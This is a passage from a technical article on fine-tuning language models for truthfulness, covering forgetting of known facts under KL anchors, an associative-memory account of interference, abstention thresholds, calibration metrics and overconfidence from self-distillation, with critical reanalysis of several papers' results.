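The last column shows how often a judge model rated the model's response above a reference response. The anchor did not make the model worse at following instructions, and the two-point difference from standard fine-tuning is within the normal variation of this test.

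The drops of 7.4 and 1.7 points are both measured from 86.9%, a peak that only the standard run reached. This makes standard fine-tuning look more harmful than a comparison with the untrained model does. The final difference between standard fine-tuning and the anchor is 5.7 points, or 13 of the 229 questions, which supports the controlled experiment but is much weaker evidence on its own.

### Invented cities and random identifiers

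The forgetting has at least three possible explanations. Fine-tuning could teach the model to answer even when it doesn't know. New facts could use up limited storage. Or new facts could interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had city-like names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models learned all the new facts with both kinds of name. With a million facts, the city-like names lowered held-out accuracy by up to 39 points. The identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million.

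Limited storage can't easily explain this, since both sets contained the same number of facts. A general habit of guessing can't either, because both sets trained the model to answer questions about places it didn't know. The model could still have learned to guess only for city-like names, so two further tests are useful.

In the first experiment, the researchers replaced one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of random identifiers. They measured how similar the untrained model's representations of each set of names were to those of real cities, then trained on 10,000 facts from each set.

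| Names | Similarity to real cities | Drop in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The second test measured how much the model's internal representations of the held-out places changed. Standard fine-tuning on city-like names moved them by about 11% in cosine distance. Fine-tuning on identifiers, or on city-like names with the anchor, moved them by about 5%, which matches the change from learning the format.

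Together, these tests make interference the best-supported explanation. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) independently supports it, reporting that the old facts models forgot were mostly the ones whose gradients conflicted most strongly with those of the new facts.

The effect may differ in size for real facts. The invented places had randomly assigned countries, so a name that sounded Italian was often paired with a country other than Italy. Such pairings contradict the clues that real names give, whereas a real town that is new to the model usually has a name typical of its country.

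### An associative-memory account

Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with a simplified model of how a network stores facts. Each subject $x$, such as Milan, has an internal representation $k_x$, called its key. Each possible answer $y$, such as Italy, has a vector $u_y$ that determines its logit. One matrix $W$ stores every fact as a product of the two, and multiplying by a key retrieves the answer:

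$$W=\sum_x u_{f(x)}k_x^\top,\qquad s_y(x)=u_y^\top W k_x$$

Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$, and $s_y(x)$ is the logit of $y$. A training step on a new fact, with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$, adds

$$\Delta W_j=\eta\,(u_{a_j}-\bar u_j)\,k_{x_j}^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u_j$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities for them. The step raises the new answer and lowers the others. Because all facts share the same matrix, it also changes the logits for an old subject $x_h$:

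$$\delta_y(x_h)=\eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\rangle\cdot\langle k_{x_j},k_{x_h}\rangle$$

The first factor depends on the answers, and the second is the overlap between the new key and the old one. When the overlap is zero, learning the new fact doesn't affect the old one.

Suppose the new fact is that Bergadena is in Greece, and the model gives Bergadena probabilities of 0.1 for Greece, 0.6 for Italy and 0.3 for Spain. For simplicity, let $\eta$ be 1 and the answer vectors be perpendicular and of length 1. If Bergadena's key has an overlap of 0.5 with Milan's, the step raises Milan's logit for Greece by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and lowers its logit for Italy by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so Italy's lead over Greece shrinks by 0.75. If the lead was 2, three such steps would make the model place Milan in Greece, compared with 27 steps if the overlap were 0.05.

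Different new facts push Milan towards different countries, so their effects partly cancel. What remains behaves like random noise that grows with the number of facts. Treating it as a bell curve gives the central formula:

$$S_h=\sum_{j}\langle k_{x_j},k_{x_h}\rangle^2,\qquad P(x_h\text{ is lost})\approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{d}{S_h}}\right)$$

The function $g$ decreases as its argument grows, $m_h$ is the correct answer's lead before training, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key. Forgetting is therefore more likely with a higher learning rate, more new facts or greater overlap, and less likely when the old fact's correct answer had a larger lead. This last prediction fits the larger losses among facts the model recalled less reliably. It also fits a result in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), where OLMo-2-7B forgot less of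 the material that its base version had predicted better.

The formula is less successful at predicting the amount of forgetting. If the similarities in the table are used as the overlaps, $S_h$ is about 40 times larger for a million identifiers than for 10,000 city-like names. The identifiers should then cause more forgetting, but they caused at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the city-like names. Raw similarity is probably the wrong measure of overlap, perhaps because the representations of any two names have a lot in common. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting. Its derivation also assumes that every new fact has a different answer, but many facts in their data had the same country as the answer.

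### Why a penalty on outputs works better

A penalty on weight changes depends on the size of $\Delta W_j$, which is $\eta\,\|u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\|\,\|k_{x_j}\|$. This expression does not involve Milan. If the keys for Bergadena and "Loc_fcfb46ee" have the same length and the model starts with the same probabilities for both, placing either one in Greece gives the same penalty, even though only Bergadena could damage what the model knows about Milan. The penalty can therefore protect the model's knowledge of Milan only by restricting all learning.

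Interference changes the logits, and a KL penalty responds directly to those changes. Milan isn't in the training data, so the penalty can only protect it indirectly. The data may include Turin, whose key is similar to Milan's, and keeping Turin's probabilities steady limits the changes that would also affect Milan. The anchor also reduces how much each new fact changes the model, because training no longer drives the new answer's probability towards 1. The experiments don't show how much each effect contributes.

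Kaplan and colleagues limited the KL term to the anchor's 76 most likely tokens at each position, which held 91 to 92% of the probability. With 10,000 city-like names, the model lost about 3 points on held-out facts. It lost about 10 points with 76 random tokens instead, with a penalty on weight changes, or with standard fine-tuning. The anchor seems to work by preserving the balance between likely answers, such as Italy and its closest competitors.

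### Does KL drift predict forgetting?

If interference works through the outputs, how far a model's outputs have moved might predict how much it has forgotten. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) had already found such a link. It measured the forward KL from the original model to the fine-tuned one on the new task, which requires no data from old tasks.

Their clearest evidence comes from a small image network that first learned to classify handwritten digits and clothing, and was then trained only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the task had many solutions. A curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of weight change explained 34 to 58%. For Qwen2.5-3B, trained on mathematics, science or tool use, the KL curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

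Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than fine-tuning on fixed answers, and it also changed the model's distribution less. To test whether the smaller change explained the reduced forgetting, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal worked out which correct labels for the digit task would change the network's distribution least. Fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The checker target $p_c$ follows the same principle.

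New facts usually leave no such choice. The gum question has two accepted answers, and the minimum $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_0)$ for a model that gives only accepted answers is 0.92. If a question has one correct answer and the base model gives it a probability of 0.001, the minimum is $-\log 0.001$, or 6.9.

Later tests of whether KL predicts forgetting had mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one dataset of new knowledge and often a negative one on another, although each correlation used only six results. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found a link between KL and forgetting for evolution strategies, a training method based on random changes to the weights, but not for GRPO. The GRPO runs included a KL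 penalty, which may have kept drift too small to show a pattern.

A guarantee does exist if the KL comes from the old questions themselves. *TMS* (2026) proves that, for any score between 0 and 1,

$$|\text{change in average score}|\le\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)}\right]$$

where the average is over the old questions. If the KL is 0.005 on each of them, accuracy can't change by more than 10 points. KL on the new questions offers no such guarantee, and the invented places suggest why. Learning a million identifiers must have changed the model's answers to the new questions a great deal, but it caused almost no forgetting. A developer who wants to monitor forgetting should therefore also measure KL on a sample of old questions.

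### Other ways to protect old facts

If the model doesn't need new facts, the simplest option is to prevent it from learning them. Training only the attention layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B taught it the format and preserved the old facts, and the model learned just 1% of the new ones. This would suit a change of tone or answer format. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, restricting training to the attention weights did not prevent forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one of the attention block's projection matrices.

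Another approach is to change the training text. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had Llama-2-chat-7B rewrite each training answer in its own words, using the original as a reference, and then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. The model's accuracy on school mathematics was 29.4% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a tool-use dataset, it was 29.1% with the rewritten answers and 21.5% with the original ones.

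This protected skills, but the study provides little evidence about whether it protects known facts, because neither version of the training changed general-knowledge scores much. Rewriting also can't make a new fact familiar. "Bergadena lies in Greece" may be worded more naturally for the model than the original sentence, but "Greece" is just as unexpected.

Training on text from the original model may not be enough to prevent forgetting, even for skills. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers, all generated before training, caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch substantially reduced the forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most settings, so most of the protection seems to have come from training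 the model on text it generated as it learned.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses on-policy context distillation, with an example answer or an article in the teacher's prompt. On tool-use problems, the teacher was 0.68 nats from the original model, while a model fine-tuned on the example answers was 1.26 nats away.

After training on articles about natural disasters in 2025, Qwen2.5-7B answered 89% of questions with every detail correct using their method, compared with 80% using ordinary fine-tuning. Their method took about four times as long. They measured forgetting in experiments that taught the model skills, so the results don't show whether learning about the disasters made it forget other facts.

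An anchor can also use text unrelated to the new facts. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) measured the KL to the original model on 100 random sentences from Wikipedia and books at each update. These sentences cover more of what the model knows than the training examples do, but using them requires extra computation. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes mixing the original training data into fine-tuning as the most effective protection, but notes that this data is rarely available.

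### Old falsehoods and other limits

Kaplan and colleagues tested models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that don't reason before answering, and their controlled experiments used short questions with one-step answers. They use "hallucination" to mean only a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the anchor reduces invented answers about subjects the model never knew. Some of the lost facts may still be stored in the model but harder to retrieve.

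The most serious limit for truthfulness is that an anchor preserves old falsehoods along with old truths. Suppose the anchor assigns a probability of 0.30 to the true answer about gum, 0.60 to the myth and 0.10 to "I don't know", and the training data includes the question with the correct answer. With the settings above, the combined loss is lowest when the trained model's probabilities are about 0.68, 0.31 and 0.01. The true answer becomes the most likely, but a model that samples its answers would still repeat the myth almost a third of the time.

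Training doesn't correct myths that are missing from its data, and the anchor may also stop corrections from spreading to related myths. The experiments couldn't detect that effect, because every held-out question in the main test was one the model had reliably answered correctly. A developer could leave out the KL term on questions that the anchor gets wrong, but would first need a reliable way to find them.

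## Setting a target for how confident the model should sound

A student can match its target perfectly and still give false answers most of the time. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a little-known scientist, and the target gives the right date a probability of 0.40 and spreads the other 0.60 over wrong dates. A student that matches this target exactly names a wrong date in 60% of its samples, even if the target is perfectly calibrated. Always giving the most likely date wouldn't help, because over many such questions that date is also wrong 60% of the time. More training can't remove these errors, because the KL divergence is already zero. The target itself has to assign probability to hedging or abstaining on questions like this one.

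Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pre-training causes this problem even if every training text is true. A well-calibrated base model will make errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would no longer match the text it learned from.

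Asking a model to abstain may not stop it from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

### A threshold for answering

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it must be before it answers. With a threshold of $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth more than abstaining when

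$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p>t$$

The table applies this rule to the birthday question, where $p$ is 0.40.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | Answer |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 0.50 | 1 | −0.20 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.40 | Abstain |
| 0.90 | 9 | −5.00 | Abstain |

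(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

A threshold of 0 is ordinary right-or-wrong grading, under which abstaining is never the best choice. Suppose a model has a 0.90 chance of being right on 50 questions and a 0.40 chance on another 50. If it answers everything, it gets about 65 right and 35 wrong. If it abstains on the harder half, it gets about 45 right and 5 wrong. Abstaining cuts false answers by 30 but lowers accuracy from 65% to 45%. With a threshold of 0.50, answering everything scores 30 and abstaining on the harder half scores 40. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature* by the same team, argues that grading by accuracy rewards unwarranted guessing.

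The threshold also determines how much credit "I don't know" deserves, which the gum example left open. Shifting and rescaling the three scores doesn't change the best choice, so we can give a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0. "I don't know" then scores $t$, so the 0.5 in the gum example corresponds to a threshold of 0.50.

However, putting these scores into the formula for $p^*$ doesn't produce a target for abstention. The scorer has access to the right answer, so it always rates that answer above "I don't know", even when the student has no way of finding it. To teach abstention, a developer has to measure which questions the student can answer, for example by sampling eight answers to each training question. With a threshold of 0.50, if three answers are right, the success rate is 0.375 and the target is "I don't know". If seven are right, the target is the correct answer.

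A model that is unsure of a full answer can sometimes give a less specific one. Kalai and colleagues describe "behavioral calibration", in which a model gives the most useful response that it is at least $t$ confident in. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.40 to an exact birthday and 0.90 to the birthday being in autumn. With $t = 0.75$, it should say "in autumn".

### Measuring stated confidence

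A model can also state its confidence as a number and let the user decide. Expected calibration error (ECE) applies to stated confidence too. It measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $r_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-r_i)^2$$

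Lower is better for both measures. Suppose three models each answer the same ten questions and get six right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.9 for five answers (four right), 0.3 for five (two right) | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 every time | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a strictly higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The model that always gives a confidence of 0.6 has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to trust. The model that gives 0.9 or 0.3 has a worse ECE but a better Brier score, because it partly separates right answers from wrong ones. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model gives it confidence $c$, the expected Brier score is $p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2$. This is lowest at $c=p$, so a model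 can't lower its expected score by misreporting its confidence.

### A teacher that has seen the answer

In self-distillation where the teacher is given the answer, the teacher's confidence is a poor target for the student. Suppose the student gets a chemistry question right in three of eight attempts, so its stated confidence should be about 0.375. The teacher has the solution in its prompt, so it is almost certain to be right and outputs a confidence of 1.0. The loss covers the confidence tokens as well as the answer tokens, so it trains the student to output 1.0 too.

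*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem in three propositions, which it calls the information gap, entropy collapse and optimism bias.

Under the information-gap assumption, the teacher's context helps predict whether an answer is right, beyond what the question reveals. The student sees only the question, so it can't work out the teacher's exact chance of success. The guess with the lowest average squared error is the teacher's average chance across contexts. If half the contexts give the teacher a 0.9 chance and half give it 0.1, the best guess is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.16. The proof equates this best guess with the student's own success rate.

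Entropy collapse assumes that the context carries information about the text of the answer. Answers then vary less, on average, once the context is known:

$$H(A\mid X,Z)=H(A\mid X)-I(A;Z\mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the question, $Z$ the context and $A$ the answer. $H$ is entropy, and $I$ is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer. The equation doesn't establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that reverse KL makes the student artificially certain. Suppose two contexts are equally common, and the teacher gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in one context and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other. The teacher is fairly certain each time, but reverse KL trains the student towards the normalised geometric mean, which is 0.5 for each answer. The student becomes more certain only if the contexts tend to favour the same answer, as correct solutions to one problem usually do.

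The argument for optimism bias rests on the assumption that the contexts make the teacher right more often than the student. Its conclusion, that the teacher's success rate overstates the student's, is little more than that assumption restated, but it describes actual training best, because developers choose contexts that contain correct answers. The assumption is also incompatible with the proof of the information gap, in which the teacher's average success rate equals the student's. If a teacher that always sees a correct solution is right 95% of the time, the best estimate of its chance of success is about 95%, even on a question that the student gets right only 37.5% of the time.

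There may also be a simpler cause. In one of the methods Zhang and colleagues tested, the example answer in the teacher's prompt ended with "Confidence: 1.0", so the teacher could copy that number.

### Does distillation make overconfidence worse?

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on tasks that required calling a software tool correctly. They used two existing forms of self-distillation. SDFT, from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, puts an example answer in the teacher's prompt. SDPO, from Hübotter and colleagues, uses one of the student's successful attempts.

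The table gives mean stated confidence in per cent. The gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and test | Untrained: confidence | Gap | SDFT: confidence | Gap | SDPO: confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 89.7 | 58.7 | 97.2 | 48.1 | 93.5 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 97.1 | 32.4 | 99.6 | 32.0 | 97.3 | 31.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 83.1 | 49.3 | 88.2 | 43.0 | 94.9 | 31.9 |
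| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 91.1 | 36.7 | 98.1 | 30.5 | 98.5 | 30.5 |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, distillation raised mean confidence in all eight comparisons with the untrained model, but it raised accuracy by more, so the gap between the two shrank every time. The untrained models were already so confident that they had little room to become more so. ECE and the Brier score also improved in all eight comparisons. These results contradict the paper's claim that distillation systematically worsens overconfidence and widens the gap.

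The figures support the weaker claim that distillation leaves severe overconfidence in place. The gap was still above 30 points in seven of the eight cases. Distillation can also make the confidence less informative. On the tool tasks, SDFT lowered Qwen3-8B's ranking score from 0.396 to 0.085. The model gave nearly every answer a confidence of about 1.0, and the ranking score gives no credit for ties. SDFT also lowered Olmo's ranking score on chemistry from 0.488 to 0.397, but the ranking score rose in the other six comparisons.

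### Using the student's own success rate

The remedy from Zhang and colleagues, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), keeps the teacher's guidance on the answer but replaces its confidence. For each question, the student makes eight attempts and a checker marks them. If three are right, the target confidence is 3/8, or 0.375. The method replaces the confidence stated in the student's answer, and any stated in the teacher's prompt, with this number, then computes the reverse KL as usual. New attempts during training keep the target up to date as the student improves.

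Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. The target can only be a multiple of 0.125, and its standard deviation is 0.17 when the true success rate is 0.375. With a single attempt, the target could only be 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with four attempts or fewer remained overconfident.

Every answer to a question also gets the same target. The student learns to output 0.375 whether its answer is right or wrong, so the method can teach it which questions are hard but not which of its answers to a hard question are wrong.

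The table gives accuracy in per cent, along with ECE and the ranking score.

| Model and training | Chemistry: accuracy | ECE | Ranking | Tools: accuracy | ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 31.0 | 0.587 | 0.307 | 64.7 | 0.324 | 0.396 |
| SDFT | 49.1 | 0.486 | 0.387 | 67.6 | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| SDFT with CaOPD | 50.0 | 0.266 | 0.599 | 70.6 | 0.228 | 0.555 |
| SDPO | 80.6 | 0.157 | 0.571 | 66.2 | 0.298 | 0.504 |
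| SDPO with CaOPD | 80.3 | 0.141 | 0.669 | 70.9 | 0.133 | 0.573 |
| Olmo-3-7B, untrained | 33.8 | 0.492 | 0.488 | 54.4 | 0.367 | 0.351 |
| SDFT | 45.2 | 0.429 | 0.397 | 67.6 | 0.304 | 0.503 |
| SDFT with CaOPD | 44.8 | 0.176 | 0.568 | 72.1 | 0.177 | 0.580 |
| SDPO | 63.0 | 0.286 | 0.505 | 68.0 | 0.314 | 0.494 |
| SDPO with CaOPD | 64.0 | 0.241 | 0.654 | 67.6 | 0.180 | 0.562 |

The new target improved ECE and ranking in all eight comparisons with ordinary distillation, and accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. The apparent accuracy gains on the tool tasks are weak evidence. The untrained and SDFT figures for those tasks are all multiples of 1/68, which suggests a test of 68 questions, so the rise from 67.6% to 70.6% would be two more correct answers.

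A small gap between mean confidence and accuracy can hide large errors. With SDFT and CaOPD, Qwen3-8B's mean confidence on the tool tasks was within a point of its accuracy, but its ECE was 0.228. The model was overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, and these errors cancelled out in the average.

The improvement carried over only partly to new kinds of question. After training on tool tasks with SDFT and CaOPD, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.358 on chemistry, compared with 0.599 for SDFT alone. But its ranking score was 0.348, about the same as with SDFT alone, so the model seems to have learned to be less confident in general rather than to recognise hard chemistry questions. A model trained on chemistry was still 95% confident on tool tasks, where its accuracy was 65%. Zhang and colleagues call what the student learns a "meta-skill" that generalises, but that claim is too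 strong for these results.

The method needs a way to check answers. Where none exists, Zhang and colleagues suggest having the teacher use its extra context to write a reference answer, then counting how many of the student's attempts agree with it. For Qwen3-8B on chemistry, this gave an ECE of 0.271, almost as good as the 0.266 with a real checker. A student that gives the same wrong answer eight times gets a confidence target of 0, provided the teacher's answer is right.

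### Comparison with rewards for calibration

Reinforcement learning can train confidence directly if the reward includes a scoring rule. RLCR, which Damani and colleagues published in 2025, penalises the model by its Brier score. Zhang and colleagues compared RLCR with GRPO, which rewards only right answers, and with SDPO plus CaOPD.

| Model and test | GRPO: accuracy | ECE | RLCR: accuracy | ECE | CaOPD: accuracy | ECE |
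|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 74.5 | 0.169 | 65.8 | 0.143 | 80.3 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 65.7 | 0.304 | 61.9 | 0.175 | 70.9 | 0.133 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 59.7 | 0.353 | 53.4 | 0.229 | 64.0 | 0.241 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 68.4 | 0.286 | 60.6 | 0.214 | 67.6 | 0.180 |

RLCR was 4 to 9 points less accurate than GRPO. CaOPD was more accurate than RLCR in every case and had a lower ECE in three of the four, although the difference for Qwen3-8B on chemistry was negligible.

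Zhang and colleagues say that scoring rules make models sacrifice accuracy to avoid penalties. The rule itself doesn't require this. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. A model that is right with probability $p$ does best by stating $p$, and its expected reward is

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

The reward still increases with accuracy, but slowly when $p$ is small. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 on a hard question adds only 0.03 to the reward, compared with 0.10 without the penalty. This weaker incentive on hard questions could explain some of the lost accuracy.

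### Losing words such as "wait" and "maybe"

Self-distillation can also remove signs of doubt from a model's reasoning. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted uses of ten words that often mark uncertainty, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe", "perhaps" and "check". They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 100 mathematics problems that it usually failed, and varied the amount of help in the prompt.

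| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning section | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Answer the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The rate of these words fell from about 14 per thousand tokens with no help to about 5 with the full solution, so shorter answers were not the only reason they became rarer.

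Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model separately on 800 correct answers written without help and on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the answers written without help, and to 20.2% after training on those written with the solution. On the easier MATH500 problems, it fell from 92.2% to 90.9% and 65.5%, respectively. The answers written with the solution were also about one-sixth as long, so the larger drops could come from missing steps as well as missing expressions of doubt.

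The effect of on-policy self-distillation depended on the subject. In chemistry, SDPO shortened the model's answers and quickly raised its score on questions like those it trained on. In mathematics, with the full solution in the teacher's prompt, the score on the training problems dropped and stayed below GRPO's. On competition problems outside the training data, SDPO lowered accuracy by about 40% on AIME24 and 15% on the easier AMC23, while GRPO slightly raised it on both.

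Training scores can fail to reveal that a model is getting worse on other problems. When Qwen3-8B was trained with a teacher that saw only the solution without its reasoning section, SDPO and GRPO reached similar scores on the training problems, but the SDPO model got steadily worse on AIME24. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model can do without expressions of doubt on a narrow set of familiar tasks, but needs them to notice and correct its mistakes on unfamiliar problems.

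Self-distillation with a known solution can lower or raise mathematics scores. It raised them for Zhao and colleagues, who capped how much any one vocabulary entry could add to the loss. The cap may have helped by protecting words like "maybe".

Losing words like "maybe" from the reasoning is different from losing a hedge in the final answer, because a user may never read the reasoning. A model could reason without any "maybe" and still end with a well-calibrated confidence estimate. But correcting the final confidence, as CaOPD does, would not restore the checks that the model has stopped making while it reasons.

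### Does a student inherit its target's calibration?

Some confidence targets need neither a checker nor a reference answer. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, adjust a model's stated confidence while it answers a stream of questions. They get the target by asking a frozen copy of the model whether the answer is true.

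Models tend to rate any plausible answer as true, so the method compares an answer's rating with the ratings of alternative answers. The simplest way to do this is to divide the answer's rating by the sum of all the ratings. An answer rated 0.9 alongside four alternatives rated 0.6 each then gets 0.9/3.3, or about 0.27. When this corrected rating differs clearly from the model's stated confidence, a small update to the weights moves the confidence towards it. The loss is a squared error rather than a KL divergence, and the target is never more than 0.075 from the current confidence.

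The experiment used 2,000 questions, 500 each from TruthfulQA and three benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For Llama-3.2-3B, it also included a second signal, the agreement among ten sampled answers. AUROC in the table is a ranking score that gives half credit for ties, so a score of 0.5 is chance level.

| Training signal | Signal's own ECE | Trained model's ECE | Trained model's AUROC |
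|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.170 | 0.510 |
| True-or-false judgement | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.587 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.093 | 0.432 | 0.443 |

The model trained on true-or-false judgements was slightly better calibrated than its signal, and the one trained on agreement was far worse calibrated than its signal and worse than the untrained model. Neither result fits Hedna and colleagues' conclusion that a trained model "inherits the calibration of its target".

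Part of the explanation is that agreement was calibrated for a different set of answers. Its ECE of 0.093 was measured on the most common answer among the ten samples, which was right 62.4% of the time, while the trained model gave a single answer and was right 56.4% of the time. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the agreement signal can't have averaged more than 0.717. A model that copied this average would be overconfident by at most 0.153, much less than 0.432.

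Hedna and colleagues attribute the rest to overconfidence in the signal, which training amplified, but this can't fully explain it either. Their method averages over ten confidence levels, so stated confidence never exceeds 0.95. Even if the model's confidence were always 0.95, its ECE would be only 0.386 at this accuracy. To reach 0.432, the model must also have been underconfident on some answers. The AUROC of 0.443 fits this, since it means that training distorted the signal enough that right answers tended to get lower confidence than wrong ones.

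The argument for inheritance assumes that the student has enough capacity and trains until it matches the target on every question. Hedna and colleagues instead made small updates on about a quarter of the questions, and each update could affect the model's confidence on all the others.

A student that can't fully match its target may have a lower ECE. In the small example with ten questions, the confidences of 0.9 and 0.3 had an ECE of 0.10. If a student can't distinguish the two kinds of question, squared error trains it to give a confidence of 0.6 every time. Its ECE is then 0, but its confidence is useless for choosing between answers.

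Something like this seems to have happened with the true-or-false signal. The trained Llama-3.2-3B had a Brier score of 0.241, and it would have scored 0.244 by stating its overall accuracy every time. The other two models did worse than they would have by following that rule. Gemma 2-2B scored 0.254 compared with 0.250, and Phi-3.5-Mini scored 0.251 compared with 0.223. The models' stated confidence varied, but not in a way that helped much.

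The comparison of signals used only one small model, so it shows that a poor choice of signal can do serious harm, but not how often it does. It also doesn't support using a signal's own ECE to predict the result. A developer has to measure the trained model's confidence on its own answers, and check ranking as well as ECE.

The TruthfulQA results show why ranking matters. Training with the true-or-false signal lowered Llama-3.2-3B's ECE from 0.372 to 0.068, but the model still tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Its AUROC was only 0.454, even though the signal itself separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.818.

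## Checking whether the model has become more truthful

A falling loss shows that the student is getting closer to its target, but the target may be wrong, and training may have changed the student in other ways. A developer therefore has to test truthfulness separately and run the same tests on the model from before this training for comparison.

### The test plan

The plan first scores the model's open-ended answers for truth and informativeness together, because a model can raise its truth score just by refusing to answer. Li and colleagues introduced Inference-Time Intervention in 2023 and compared it with fine-tuning and with a prompt containing example answers. The table gives their results for LLaMA-7B as percentages. Each method used 5% of the TruthfulQA questions.

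| Method | True | True × informative | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 47.1 | 36.1 | 24.2 |
| Example answers in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 49.1 | 43.5 | 25.9 |

Fine-tuning raised the share of true answers by 15.5 points, but raised the product of the true and informative shares by only 5.6 because the informative share fell from about 97% to 77% (calculated by dividing the product by the share of true answers).

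Multiplying the share of true answers by the share of informative answers can also mislead. Suppose a model says "I don't know" to half the questions and answers the rest with myths. Half its answers are true and half are informative, so the product is 25%, yet no answer is both. Counting the answers that are both true and informative is safer.

The next test uses questions that the model reliably answered correctly before training and that the training data doesn't cover. If training corrects 50 answers about myths but makes 50 of these answers wrong, the overall score stays the same, so these questions need a separate score.

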